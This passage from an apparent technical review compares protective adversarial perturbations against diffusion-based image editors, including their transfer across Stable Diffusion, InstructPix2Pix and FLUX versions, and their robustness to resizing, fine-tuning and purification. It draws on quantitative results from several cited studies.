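Images crafted on version 1.5 lowered the score by 4.85 points on version 1.5 and by 3.55 points on version 2.1. The drop on version 2.1 was 88% of the drop caused by version 2.1's own images. Version 1.5's images also lowered version 1.4's score more than version 1.4's own images did. Transfer from version 2.1 to version 1.5 almost failed, with a score of 33.94, barely below the 34.18 for random noise. Transfer to InstructPix2Pix was also weak, as version 1.5's images lowered the score by 1.15 points, compared with 0.47 for noise.

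From this asymmetry, *On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* concludes that version 2 inherited the defects of version 1 and added new ones. The conclusion depends on each version of Stable Diffusion continuing the training of the previous one. But Choi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *DiffusionGuard*, state that version 2.0 was trained from scratch, not from the weights of version 1.2. Version 2.1 builds on 2.0, so its denoiser can't have inherited defects from version 1 through its weights.

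Adversarial images transferred between the two Inception v3 classifiers that Kurakin and colleagues had trained from different random starting points. Similar architectures and training data are therefore enough to produce some transfer, even without shared weights. A shared encoder could increase transfer, but it can't explain why transfer works in only one direction.

The claim that version 2.1 is more vulnerable has better support. Images crafted on InstructPix2Pix lowered version 2.1's score by 1.51 points, about twice their effect on version 1.5, although random noise affected version 2.1 less. Part of the asymmetry could also come from version 2.1 being a poor surrogate for crafting images.

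Choi and colleagues ran another test between the two families, using inpainting models. Their method, DiffusionGuard, attacks only the first denoising step. They had noticed that inpainting models produce fine details such as a face in that step, whereas ordinary diffusion models begin with coarse outlines. They suggest that this is because inpainting models learn to copy the part of the picture that the mask preserves. The attack makes the first noise prediction as large as possible:

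$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{M}\,\big\lVert \hat n_\theta(z_T, T, M, x+\delta)\big\rVert_2^2 .$$

Here $z_T$ is random noise at the highest noise level $T$, and $M$ is a mask around the sensitive part of the picture. At each step the attack shrinks the owner's mask by random amounts, because a stranger will draw the mask differently. This resembles input diversity, but it varies the mask instead of the photograph. In an ablation, varying the mask improved every measure on new masks but made little difference on the original one. Random variation during crafting can therefore help an attack on a latent diffusion model, at least when it imitates a change the target will make.

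The images came from a surrogate inpainting model based on version 1.2, and the target was an inpainting model based on version 2.0. The test covered 42 pictures, five masks and ten prompts, with a budget of 16. Every method had 90 seconds of computing time per picture. Each cell lists the value for the surrogate first and the target second. Lower values indicate stronger protection.

| Measure | PhotoGuard | AdvDM | DiffusionGuard |
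|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR, original mask | 12.87 → 14.85 | 13.62 → 14.95 | 12.60 → 14.97 |
| PSNR, new masks | 14.53 → 16.16 | 13.37 → 14.67 | 13.19 → 15.12 |
| CLIP score, original mask | 27.89 → 28.34 | 30.04 → 28.98 | 26.55 → 28.03 |
| CLIP score, new masks | 30.30 → 30.32 | 30.97 → 30.21 | 29.05 → 29.96 |

All three methods changed the edits less on the new model, as the higher PSNR values show. DiffusionGuard's advantage over PhotoGuard in CLIP score also shrank, from 1.34 to 0.31 points on the original mask and from 1.25 to 0.36 on the new ones. Choi and colleagues say that their method remained effective after transfer while the others failed. The example pictures support this more clearly than the averages do.

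The CLIP scores are hard to interpret because the comparison has no scores for unprotected pictures on the new model. AdvDM's scores fell after transfer, which would suggest stronger protection if the two models scored equally on unprotected pictures. More likely, the new model matches prompts less closely even with unprotected pictures.

*DIA* (2025) attacks editors based on deterministic inversion, which runs the denoising process backwards to find the noise that would regenerate a photograph. The editor then starts from that noise. *DIA* also found partial transfer between the families. Images crafted on version 1.4 still disrupted edits by versions 2.0 and 2.1, though less than edits by version 1.4.

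### Choosing noise levels

Chen and colleagues tested whether the choice of surrogate could explain such results. They treated each of the denoiser's 1,000 noise levels as a separate surrogate and divided the levels into ten bands. They then ran AdvDM, the Monte Carlo attack, on one band at a time, with 40 steps of one grey level and a budget of 8. The photographs came from the same collection as in *On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models*. They counted a higher FID between the edited pictures and the original photographs as success.

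| Surrogate and attack | Version 1.4 | Version 1.5 | Version 2.1 | InstructPix2Pix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 164.28 | 166.51 | 195.82 | 130.41 |
| Version 1.4, all noise levels | 166.86 | 173.84 | 213.68 | 180.03 |
| Version 1.4, levels 800–900 | 202.56 | 200.74 | 251.58 | 188.60 |
| Version 2.1, all noise levels | 167.58 | 167.57 | 205.71 | 158.43 |
| Version 2.1, levels 800–900 | 167.19 | 169.71 | 202.05 | 160.66 |

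When the attack on version 1.4 used all noise levels, it hardly affected that model's own edits. Using only levels 800–900 raised the FID from 166.86 to 202.56 without extra computation, and the gain transferred to the other models.

Chen and colleagues set the edit strength to 0.7, so Stable Diffusion starts an edit at about noise level 700 and works downwards. The editor therefore never used the higher levels at which the attack was computed, but the choice of those levels still mattered. Evidently, a surrogate can be useful without performing the same computation as the target. DiffusionGuard also attacks at high noise levels, for a different reason, and did better than AdvDM and PhotoGuard on inpainting.

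Images crafted on version 1.4 also did more damage to version 2.1 than images crafted on version 2.1 itself, with an FID of 251.58 compared with 205.71. This differs from classifiers, where crafting an image on the target itself normally gives the strongest attack. The result fits the asymmetry in the CLIP scores and suggests that version 2.1's images fail on version 1.5 partly because they are weak to begin with. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the residual-block attack worked well on version 2.1 itself and still failed on version 1.5.

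Chen and colleagues attribute the pattern to the smoother loss at high noise levels in version 1, although they measured gradient size rather than smoothness. They ran two controls to rule out other explanations.

The first control was a longer attack. If levels 800–900 only made the attack converge faster, more steps should have closed the gap. These are the FID values for images crafted on version 1.4:

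| Noise levels | Steps | On version 1.4 | On version 2.1 | On InstructPix2Pix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 40 | 166.86 | 213.68 | 180.03 |
| All | 500 | 170.74 | 225.97 | 185.13 |
| All | 1,000 | 173.77 | 230.73 | 184.93 |
| 800–900 | 40 | 202.56 | 251.58 | 188.60 |
| 800–900 | 500 | 243.93 | 279.78 | 192.93 |

A thousand steps over all noise levels were less effective than 40 steps at the chosen ones. On classifiers, the plain attack usually overfitted in longer runs and transferred less well, and momentum delayed the decline. In this experiment, with all noise levels, 500 steps worked better than 40 on the three targets in the table and equally well on version 1.5. The random noise draws may prevent overfitting, as random alterations of the image do on classifiers. Whatever the reason, momentum has less overfitting to reduce in a Monte Carlo attack.

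For the other control, Chen and colleagues attacked one noise level at a time, because surrogates in the high-noise bands have more similar gradients, which could have explained the result. On version 2.1, attacking only level 100 gave an FID of 195.41, no better than no attack. Attacking only level 500 gave 213.9, and only level 1,000 gave 243.57. A single well-chosen level therefore outperformed a mixture of all 1,000. This weakens the case for treating the levels as an ensemble and combining them with momentum, since adding poor surrogates to a good one seems to weaken the attack.

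Neither control rules out noise in the gradient. Each step draws a new noise array, even at a single noise level, and the gradients may agree more closely at some levels than at others. A run of 1,000 steps doesn't average this noise well, because each step moves a pixel by one grey level and the budget allows only eight. After a few hundred steps, new moves mostly replace old ones. Momentum, smaller steps or several draws per step would average the gradients better. Running AdvDM with momentum over all noise levels would show how much of the advantage at levels 800–900 comes from cleaner gradients, but Chen and colleagues did not try this.

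Their data also complicate the finding that InstructPix2Pix resists transfer. With images from levels 800–900, its FID rose by 58 points, more than that of any other target, while its CLIP score fell only from 34.53 to 33.93. In one example, the prompt described a man blowing out the candles on a cake, and InstructPix2Pix turned the cake into a head with candles burning above it. The output lost the photograph's composition but still contained much of what the prompt described. The cross-model comparison in *On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* used only CLIP scores, which barely change with this kind of damage.

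InstructPix2Pix also differs in that it takes the photograph's latent as an extra input instead of starting from a noised copy, so it has no edit-strength setting. The perturbation may therefore reach the denoiser more directly, which could explain why AdvDM with all noise levels raised the FID by 50 points on InstructPix2Pix but by less than three on its own surrogate.

### Attacks on a shared encoder

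Encoder attacks transferred between versions of Stable Diffusion with almost no loss. In *On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models*, adversarial images made with the encoders of versions 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1 were tested on other versions. On version 2.1, they produced CLIP scores of 30.60, 30.65 and 30.62. On version 1.5, the scores were 33.82, 33.82 and 33.84. Chen and colleagues found the same with Mist, which they ran as a pure encoder attack with a chosen target image. On version 1.4, the FID was 181.72 for images made with its own encoder and 182.05 for images made with version 2.1's.

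Such similar scores suggest that the three versions use the same encoder weights. They aren't proof, since separately trained encoders might respond alike, but two studies with different losses and measures agree closely. The simplest explanation is that the "transfer" between these versions is a white-box attack on one network they all contain. The encoder attack on InstructPix2Pix gave slightly different results, with a CLIP score of 31.24 on version 2.1, so InstructPix2Pix's encoder or the way the attack used it may differ a little.

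Reliable transfer doesn't make an attack strong. The encoder attack in *On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* lowered version 1.4's score no more than random noise did. Mist had a larger effect, especially on inpainting. These are Chen and colleagues' FID values for an inpainting model based on version 1:

| Attack | Crafted on version 1.4 | Crafted on version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 108.04 | 108.04 |
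| Encoder attack | 156.25 | 153.58 |
| Monte Carlo attack, all noise levels | 145.78 | 126.19 |
| Monte Carlo attack, levels 800–900 | 161.83 | 123.76 |

The best Monte Carlo attack beat the encoder attack by less than six points, and only with the better surrogate. With the wrong surrogate, it was 30 points worse. An owner who doesn't know which version of Stable Diffusion a stranger will use might therefore prefer the encoder attack, which needs less computation and carries less risk.

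Later work supports this reasoning. *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier attack, posterior collapse, disrupted editing by targeting only the encoder's output distribution (the "posterior"), and that it transferred between models with the same autoencoder (the encoder and decoder together).

A pixel-space diffusion model removes noise directly from the image, so it has no encoder to attack. If the damage comes mainly from the encoder's response to small changes, images crafted on Stable Diffusion should have little effect on a pixel-space model. The experiments on latent models can't test this prediction, because all their surrogates and targets have encoders.

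### From editing to learning a new concept

A perturbation can protect a picture against one use but not another, even with the same generator. Chen and colleagues tested this with textual inversion, which teaches a model a new concept from a few example pictures. The method leaves the model's weights unchanged and adjusts the numerical representation of an invented word until prompts with that word produce similar pictures.

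In one experiment, 200 pictures of cats and aeroplanes were split into groups of five, and one new word was learned from each group. Stable Diffusion 1.5 then generated 50 pictures for each of the 40 words. Images crafted at high noise levels, which were the best levels for disrupting edits, did the least damage to the pictures generated from the new words.

Chen and colleagues attribute this to the perturbed pictures now acting as poisoned training data. In an edit, the model processes the perturbed photograph once, with everything else fixed, whereas in textual inversion an optimiser repeatedly adjusts the word to fit the perturbed pictures and may learn to ignore the perturbation. They also point out that high noise levels affect coarse structure, which a small perturbation can hardly change.

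The second explanation doesn't fit the editing results very well, since high levels worked best there with the same small budget. Because of the reversal, an owner who fears both editing and imitation can't choose an attack by testing it on only one of them. The two tests also differed in picture size and content, so the task may not account for the whole reversal.

### A flatness penalty on diffusion models

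Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested a transfer technique from classifier research more directly in *Towards Transferable Defense Against Malicious Image Edits*. Their method, TDAE, adds two components to an existing attack, one for the image and one for the prompt.

The image component is a flatness penalty, essentially the gradient norm penalty (GNP) already used on classifiers, with weight $\lambda$. The attack computes one gradient $g_1$ at the current image and another, $g_2$, a short distance $h$ further along $g_1$. If the loss rises between these two points, the attack steps along the sign of

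$$g_1 - \frac{\lambda}{h}\,(g_2-g_1).$$

With their preferred setting $\lambda/h=0.3$, this equals $1.3g_1-0.3g_2$, so a colour value whose gradient grows quickly along the path influences the direction less than one whose gradient stays the same.

Zhang and colleagues began with TPA, a method for classifiers that penalises the average gradient norm over many nearby images. They replaced the average with the largest norm nearby, and then replaced that with the norm at the current image to save computation. They acknowledge that a small gradient at one point doesn't guarantee small gradients around it.

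The prompt component searches for prompts that defeat the protection. At regular intervals, it keeps the image fixed and slightly adjusts the prompt's numerical representation until the edit looks normal again. The attack then continues against the adjusted prompt. Like input diversity, this varies the surrogates used to attack the image, but it picks difficult variations instead of random ones.

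The ablation used 100 pictures, with InstructPix2Pix as the surrogate and Stable Diffusion 3 as the unseen target. The base attack was PhotoGuard's chain attack. The table gives the LPIPS distance between edits of the protected pictures and edits of the clean ones. A larger distance is better for the picture's owner.

| Attack | On InstructPix2Pix | On Stable Diffusion 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Chain attack | 0.3157 | 0.2453 |
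| With flatness penalty | 0.3429 | 0.2524 |
| With varied prompts | 0.3694 | 0.2618 |
| With both | 0.3801 | 0.2748 |

The penalty raised LPIPS by 8.6% on the surrogate and 2.9% on the new model. A technique that specifically helps transfer should help more on the new model than on the surrogate. On classifiers, for example, momentum raised transfer when success on the surrogate was already 100%. The penalty seems mainly to strengthen the attack, and some of that gain transfers. Varying the prompt helped more than the penalty on both models.

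Zhang and colleagues added the penalty to five existing attacks, along with varied prompts for the attacks that use a prompt. This raised LPIPS in all 26 comparisons with an unseen model, but only by 0.005 to 0.050. Encoder attacks use no prompt, so any change in their results comes from the penalty alone. With Stable Diffusion 3 as the surrogate, the penalty raised one encoder attack's LPIPS by 0.008 on that model and by 0.018 on version 1.4. The gain here was larger on the unseen model, unlike in the ablation.

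Part of the gain may come from larger perturbations, as with momentum. Adding both components to the chain attack lowered the PSNR between protected and original pictures from 36.04 to 35.09, a root-mean-square change about 12% larger. Zhang and colleagues call the difference negligible to the eye, and it may well be. But they didn't compare attacks at equal perturbation size, so they can't separate the effect of size from that of flatness.

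Replacing the simple penalty with TPA in the chain attack increased the time per step from 8.83 to 89.65 seconds, but raised LPIPS on Stable Diffusion 3 only from 0.2524 to 0.2546. At 100 steps, protecting one picture would take about two and a half hours instead of 15 minutes. On classifiers, methods that average gradients over many nearby images transferred much better than those that don't. That advantage almost disappeared here, perhaps because the chain attack's gradients have other faults that sampling nearby images doesn't fix.

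Zhang and colleagues mention momentum and image shifts as earlier ways to improve transfer, but they tested neither. Their update follows the sign of the current combined gradient and doesn't accumulate past gradients. Adding momentum would have required no extra gradient computations, whereas the penalty doubles the number required.

### From Stable Diffusion to diffusion transformers

Stable Diffusion 3 replaces the U-Net with a transformer. It also stores 16 numbers at each latent position, while version 1 stores four, so the two can't share an encoder. Zhang and colleagues' results for the chain attack therefore cover a change in both the denoising network and the encoder. Each table cell gives LPIPS without and with TDAE.

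| Surrogate | On InstructPix2Pix | On version 1.4 | On version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructPix2Pix | 0.3157 → 0.3801 | 0.4658 → 0.4930 | 0.2453 → 0.2748 |
| Version 1.4 | 0.3037 → 0.3537 | 0.4989 → 0.5504 | 0.3318 → 0.3483 |
| Version 3 | 0.3013 → 0.3395 | 0.4622 → 0.4806 | 0.3921 → 0.4109 |

Version 3 was hard to attack with older surrogates. Images crafted on version 3 itself gave an LPIPS of 0.3921, compared with 0.3318 for images crafted on version 1.4 and 0.2453 for those crafted on InstructPix2Pix. TDAE closed only part of this gap. Changing the surrogate from InstructPix2Pix to version 1.4 helped more than adding both of TDAE's components.

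The results were different on the other two targets, InstructPix2Pix and version 1.4. Without TDAE, all three surrogates gave almost the same result on InstructPix2Pix, even though version 3 has a different encoder and denoiser. On version 1.4, every attack scored above 0.46, including those made on other models. The attacks may transfer well, or almost any perturbation may change these editors' output. A random-noise baseline would have distinguished these explanations, but the comparison doesn't include one. Without that baseline, scores on different targets can't be compared either. Images crafted on InstructPix2Pix seem to protect better against version 1.4 than against InstructPix2Pix itself, probably because version 1.4's edits vary more.

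Other studies report better transfer between models. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection*, trained a single perturbation to protect any picture. It makes the denoiser's cross-attention layers, which connect the image to the prompt, respond as though the picture showed something else, such as a footballer instead of a dog. An additional loss term suppresses the response to the real content. Lee and colleagues report strong transfer across diffusion models, even though the loss depends on the outputs of particular U-Net layers.

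Keeping perturbations at low spatial frequencies seems to help against transformer-based models. *BlurGuard* (2025) is a protection method that does this, according to Lee and colleagues. Its images were crafted on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev, both transformer-based, where they protected better than PhotoGuard's by every measure. They also remained effective against SimSwap, the GAN-based face swapper. Because the comparison with PhotoGuard is between two complete methods, low frequencies may not account for the whole advantage.

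Guo and colleagues measured the effect of frequency more directly on FLUX.2-klein, a recent transformer-based editor. They added noise from one frequency band at a time to eight photographs, at the resolution the editor uses internally. The lowest frequencies changed the edits most, and the effect faded towards the highest. The encoder's output instead changed most at about a fifth of the highest frequency the pixel grid can represent, or one cycle every ten pixels.

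These measurements roughly suggest that the translation-invariant attack's original 15 by 15 Gaussian kernel would suppress the frequencies to which this encoder responds most, since it removes more than nine tenths of the amplitude of a ten-pixel pattern. It would keep the even lower frequencies that change edits most. The 7 by 7 version keeps about 60% of a ten-pixel pattern and looks like a better starting point for an encoder attack. These predictions come from only eight photographs and one editor, and taking the sign of the smoothed gradient also puts some fine detail back into the perturbation.

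Smoothing would at least address a weakness of the plain attack. Guo and colleagues note that steps along the sign of the gradient produce perturbations close to white noise, which spreads its energy evenly over all frequencies. Much of that energy has little effect on the edit.

Recent protection research often avoids transfer between encoders. Guo and colleagues assume that the owner has the encoder used by the editor's family, which is public for open models, but doesn't know the rest of the editor. This assumption is reasonable for FLUX.2, but not for a commercial service that keeps its encoder secret. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports tests in which perturbations designed to transfer were ineffective against commercial editors.

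### Which differences predict failure

The best predictor of whether an encoder attack transfers is whether the target model uses the same encoder as the surrogate. When they share an encoder, the version of the denoiser hardly matters. The evidence for transfer between different encoders is mixed. Zhang and colleagues' attack on Stable Diffusion 3's encoder gave an LPIPS of 0.4434 on version 1.4, close to the 0.4658 from attacking version 1.4's own encoder. But without a random-noise control, it isn't clear how much of that effect is due to transfer.

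For attacks on the denoiser, separate training alone doesn't predict whether transfer will fail. Adversarial images made using Stable Diffusion 1.5 worked on the separately trained version 2.1, although those made using version 2.1 failed on version 1.5. InstructPix2Pix's training started from a version 1 checkpoint, yet the version 1.5 images affected it less than they affected version 2.1, at least by CLIP score. How an editing model processes the input photograph may matter more than where its weights came from.

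The effect of replacing the U-Net with a transformer is harder to isolate, because Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX also have new encoders and training. A transformer trained on latents from Stable Diffusion's old encoder would separate these changes. If an encoder attack still worked on this model but a U-Net attack didn't, the denoiser's architecture would be the likely reason the U-Net attack failed.

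A change of task is the most serious difference for someone choosing an attack, because it can reverse the ranking of methods rather than just weaken them all. They could not predict this reversal by matching the encoder more closely or using a smoother surrogate.

Transfer from version 2.1 to version 1.5 would probably be the most informative test of momentum. In that pairing, the plain attack is strong on the surrogate but barely more effective than random noise on the target, which is the same problem that momentum was designed to solve on classifiers.

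## Tests under realistic conditions: altered images, fine-tuning and off-the-shelf editors

Most experiments on protective perturbations pass the protected file straight to the generator. In practice, a website may shrink and compress a photograph on upload, and a stranger may crop it, fine-tune a model on it or submit it to a commercial editor. These conditions are a good test of input diversity and the translation-invariant attack, because both are designed to produce perturbations that still work when the image is shifted or resized.

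### Resizing, cropping and compression

*On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* altered its attacked photographs in three ways before Stable Diffusion 1.5 edited them. Without these alterations, the attack on the denoiser's residual blocks lowered the CLIP score from 34.74 to 29.89.

| Alteration of the attacked photograph | CLIP score of the edit | Share of the drop recovered |
|---|---|---|
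| None | 29.89 | – |
| Random resizing and padding | 33.84 | 81% |
| JPEG compression | 30.75 | 18% |
| Random noise | 30.75 | 18% |

Resizing and padding removed most of the attack's effect. The much weaker encoder attack scored almost the same after resizing, at 33.94, so the stronger attack kept little of its advantage. PSNR rose only from 11.82 to 12.20, but it is less useful here because padding moves everything in the picture, which lowers PSNR whether or not the attack still works.

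The perturbation worked at one size and position but mostly failed at others. The surrogate and target were the same model, so differences between models can't explain the failure. Optimising over random transformations, as expectation over transformation (EOT) does, might help, but this was not tested.

*MetaCloak* (2023) applies the idea to photographs that someone might use to fine-tune a generator. It crafts perturbations to withstand transformations, and uses meta-learning over several surrogate models so that they don't depend on any single model.

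*VETO* (Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues, 2026) measures the benefit directly in an ablation. Its method targets transformer-based editors that copy details from a reference photograph. It spreads the attention between the photograph and the picture being generated, so that the editor can't select the details it needs. The method uses momentum with a decay factor of 0.9. In the EOT version, each update averages the gradients from the original photograph and four copies that are randomly cropped, resized, rotated or compressed.

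They tested 300 pictures on the editor FLUX.2 and also tried adding the smoothing method from *BlurGuard*. The table shows the edit success rate at a budget of 8, as a percentage of the rate for unprotected pictures altered in the same way. Lower values mean stronger protection.

| Alteration before editing | VETO alone | With BlurGuard | With EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Cropping | 89 | 76 | 30 |
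| Resizing | 91 | 9 | 9 |
| Rotation | 89 | 77 | 35 |
| JPEG compression | 94 | 87 | 49 |
| JPEG compression, then resizing | 99 | 87 | 55 |
| Purification by a diffusion model | 98 | 94 | 94 |

Without EOT, each alteration removed nearly all of the protection. EOT restored much of it, except after purification. EOT also helped DeContext, an earlier method that reduces the editor's attention to the photograph. At a budget of 32, EOT lowered DeContext's relative success rate after cropping from 75% to 42%.

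However, EOT needs gradients for five copies at each update, and it made the perturbation slightly more visible, raising LPIPS from 0.167 to 0.190. At a budget of 4, EOT weakened the protection of unaltered pictures, raising relative edit success from 4% to 26%. At a budget of 16, it limited relative edit success to 16% after compression and resizing, but LPIPS reached 0.420.

JPEG compression almost eliminated VETO's protection but had little effect on the earlier attack on Stable Diffusion. The earlier attack used about three times the budget and was tested on a different editor, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

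BlurGuard matched EOT after resizing but helped much less after cropping or rotation. Shrinking a picture removes fine detail, and a smooth perturbation contains little of it. Cropping and rotation change where the perturbation lies. The translation-invariant kernel also acts mainly as a smoothing filter on classifiers, so it might protect against resizing better than against the shifts that inspired it. But the BlurGuard version also left out momentum, so smoothing wasn't the only difference.

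The EOT comparison comes closest to a direct test of input diversity on a latent diffusion editor, but its random copies combine four kinds of alteration, so the effect of shifts can't be isolated. Both versions used momentum, so the comparison doesn't measure its contribution either. Because the editor stayed the same, the gain is in robustness to altered pictures, not in transfer to other models.

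### Fine-tuning on protected pictures

Someone who wants many pictures of one person, or in one artist's style, may fine-tune a generator instead of editing a single image. In *Evaluating Adversarial Protections for Diffusion Personalization*, Ye, Chen and Wang (2025) compared eight protections against DreamBooth, which fine-tunes a model on a few pictures of a subject. They used 50 groups of portraits and 50 of artworks, protected four pictures in each group and tested perturbation budgets from 4 to 16.

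The table gives the FID and LIQE (an automatic score of image quality) of the generated pictures. Higher FID and lower LIQE mean stronger protection. ASPL and FSGM are two versions of Anti-DreamBooth, which attacks the denoiser.

| Protection | Portraits: FID | Portraits: LIQE | Artworks: FID | Artworks: LIQE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 199.9 | 2.92 | 320.6 | 2.07 |
| AdvDM | 344.2 | 1.04 | 379.5 | 1.11 |
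| ASPL | 356.4 | 1.02 | 393.3 | 1.07 |
| FSGM | 328.9 | 1.03 | 379.0 | 1.07 |
| MetaCloak | 381.3 | 1.19 | 395.5 | 1.38 |
| Mist | 379.1 | 1.76 | 410.6 | 1.85 |
| PhotoGuard | 362.6 | 1.99 | 405.8 | 2.10 |
| SDS | 374.7 | 1.81 | 413.5 | 1.89 |
| SimAC | 362.5 | 1.05 | 409.9 | 1.13 |

All eight methods raised FID, but no method was best throughout. PhotoGuard's FID on artworks was among the higher scores, but its LIQE was no worse than without protection. MetaCloak had the highest FID on portraits but only the fifth highest on artworks. SimAC, which selects noise levels for the attack, did best at a perturbation budget of 4, while MetaCloak did best on most quality measures at a budget of 16.

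Ye and colleagues also found that results varied widely from person to person, which they attribute mainly to DreamBooth's sensitivity to its training pictures. They report no tests with resizing, cropping or compression, so the comparison doesn't measure the robustness that MetaCloak was meant to add. It also can't isolate the effect of momentum or a kernel, because the eight methods differ in their losses and other components.

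Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) used human judgements in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, because these automatic scores don't show whether people would accept an imitation. They tested Anti-DreamBooth, Glaze and Mist (the last two attack the encoder) on the work of five historical and five contemporary artists. For each artist, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 protected pictures and generated images from ten prompts.

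Five annotators compared each imitation of protected work with one from a model fine-tuned on the artist's unprotected work, judging quality and style separately. They would prefer the imitation of protected work 50% of the time if protection made no difference, and never if it always spoiled the imitation. With the strongest of four methods of countering the protections, the median rate across artists was above 40% for every tool. The tools still made the imitations slightly less appealing, but they had lost most of their effect.

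Glaze also lost much of its effect even when no one tried to remove the perturbation. Annotators preferred 30% of the imitations of Glaze-protected work, whereas Glaze's original evaluation implied at most 10%. Hönig and colleagues attribute this to small differences in fine-tuning. The two fine-tuning scripts used different software libraries, models and settings, so the result may partly reflect poor transfer between models.

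The annotators were online workers because most artists the researchers approached were reluctant to join a study of the tools' weaknesses. Hönig and colleagues argue that non-artists still have relevant opinions because they may buy digital art.

Hönig and colleagues sent their findings to the makers of the tools before publication. Glaze's developers responded with version 2.1, which protects against the specific methods in the study. Hönig and colleagues reply that an update can't protect pictures that people have already downloaded, and that later imitators can adapt to it.

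Glaze's developers had earlier criticised the evaluation of another removal method, IMPRESS, for relying on automatic measures, and said that IMPRESS worked poorly on contemporary artists. Hönig and colleagues addressed both objections. Their strongest method succeeded nearly as often for historical artists (42.2%) as for contemporary ones (43.5%).

Researchers also disagree about whether imperfect protection is worth having. Grebe and colleagues argue that making unauthorised edits less likely is useful even if some still succeed. Hönig and colleagues worry that artists who trust a weak tool will publish work they would otherwise withhold. Either view can be right, depending on whether owners know how limited the protection is.

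### General image-to-image models

Removing a perturbation no longer requires a specialised tool. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need ...* (Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) reports eight case studies on six schemes, using general image-to-image models not adapted to any of the schemes. Four of the studies compared these models with specialised removal methods.

Only two of the six schemes, UnGANable and Mist, try to disrupt a generator. The others add a watermark or a tracing signal, so their failure is only indirect evidence about adversarial perturbations. The table shows the results for FLUX.1, one of the general models. Protection failed if the value afterwards is higher for UnGANable and Mist, or lower for the other four schemes.

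| Scheme | Measure | Before (%) | After FLUX.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnGANable | Reconstructed faces that match the original person | 0 | 76.1 |
| Mist | Imitations with Van Gogh among the three likeliest styles | 1.3 | 74.6 |
| SIREN | Generated images traced to protected training pictures | 100 | 1.6 |
| PRC | Watermarks detected | 100 | 25.8 |
| Tree-Ring | Watermarks detected | 100 | 79.1 |
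| VINE | Watermarks detected | 100 | 87.8 |

The Mist result is less decisive than it looks because it comes from only 19 paintings, and Van Gogh was the most likely style for just 4.1% of the imitations. In a separate test, the researchers adapted a generator to cat pictures, with and without protection, and asked 15 people to compare the outputs. Even before any attempt to remove the protection, the participants showed no significant preference for the output based on unprotected pictures. This small test suggests that Mist gave the cat pictures little protection.

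Newer models tended to do better. On images protected with UnGANable, Stable Diffusion 1.5 restored 63.3% of identities and Stable Diffusion 3 restored 77.8%. A perturbation published today may therefore become less effective as general models improve.

VINE's watermark survived best, perhaps because it is in low spatial frequencies. But a very slight crop reduced detection to 6.6%, because the signal was concentrated near the edges. Using low frequencies evidently doesn't guarantee robustness to geometric changes.

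Pleimling and colleagues also tried to strengthen UnGANable by passing the image through a general model after each step of the attack. Only about three of 17 images kept their protection. Optimising over such a model might still work, because the procedure apparently altered the image between steps without computing gradients through the alteration.

### Perturbations designed to survive purification

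Some newer protections are designed to survive purifiers such as DiffPure. In a test of 80 images on Stable Diffusion 1.4, *BlurGuard* kept 92.9% of its protective effect, measured by FID, after purification, while other methods kept 38.5% to 48.4%.

BlurGuard helped less when Grebe and colleagues added it to VETO on FLUX.2. At a budget of 16, it reduced relative edit success after purification from 84% to 65%, and EOT reduced it to 53%. The two studies used different editors and base attacks. FID is also an easier test for a protection to pass, because an edit can differ a lot from the edit of the clean image and still do what the person making it wanted.

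Purifiers are themselves hard to attack. In *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025) point out that the usual purifiers remove noise directly from pixels and have no vulnerable encoder. When the researchers attacked a purifier's training loss, the perturbation considerably changed the activations in some intermediate layers, but most of the difference disappeared by the output. Attacking Stable Diffusion's latents directly, bypassing the encoder, did far less damage than an ordinary attack on the pixels. Both results support the view that the encoder is the weak point of latent diffusion models.

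Their own method, AntiPure, attacks the purifier so that the purified picture contains errors, which fine-tuning then amplifies. It doesn't try to keep a perturbation intact through purification. One loss term encourages fine patterns in the purifier's output, and another makes the purifier respond similarly at different noise levels.

Yang and colleagues measured how closely faces generated after purification and DreamBooth resembled the real person. A lower similarity means stronger protection.

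| Photographs | Best earlier protection | AntiPure |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ | 0.642 | 0.611 |
| VGGFace2 | 0.592 | 0.548 |

The gain is modest. For CelebA-HQ, unprotected and unpurified photographs gave a similarity of 0.694, so the generated faces still resembled the person fairly closely. The comparison does not include unprotected photographs that were purified, and purification itself may account for part of the difference. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that AntiPure may not hide someone's identity, but argue that it leaves enough artefacts for people to recognise a fake.

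More purification made AntiPure more effective. As purification increased from 10 to 40 iterations on CelebA-HQ, similarity fell from 0.636 to 0.599 with AntiPure but rose from 0.602 to 0.639 with Anti-DreamBooth. Anti-DreamBooth therefore worked better against light purification, and AntiPure against heavy purification.

AntiPure needs access to the purifier's weights, and it relies on the high frequencies that BlurGuard avoids. A translation-invariant kernel would probably weaken AntiPure by smoothing away those frequencies. Perhaps no single frequency range suits every form of processing.

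### Modified and commercial editors

An owner who knows which open editor a stranger will use can protect a picture well if nobody alters it before editing it. On Flux Kontext, the method of Abdel Magid and colleagues reduced successful edits to 5.1%, compared with 24.9% for DeContext. A stranger might instead use a modified version of the editor, so Grebe and colleagues crafted images on a compressed version of FLUX.2 and tested them on four others. The table gives the share of successful edits at a budget of 4.

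| Version of FLUX.2 | Unprotected (%) | Protected with VETO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed version used as the surrogate | 81.0 | 3.3 |
| Full-precision version | 76.7 | 6.0 |
| Faster, distilled version | 76.7 | 4.3 |
| Version fine-tuned on a painting style | 66.7 | 1.3 |
| Smaller model from the same family | 70.0 | 4.3 |

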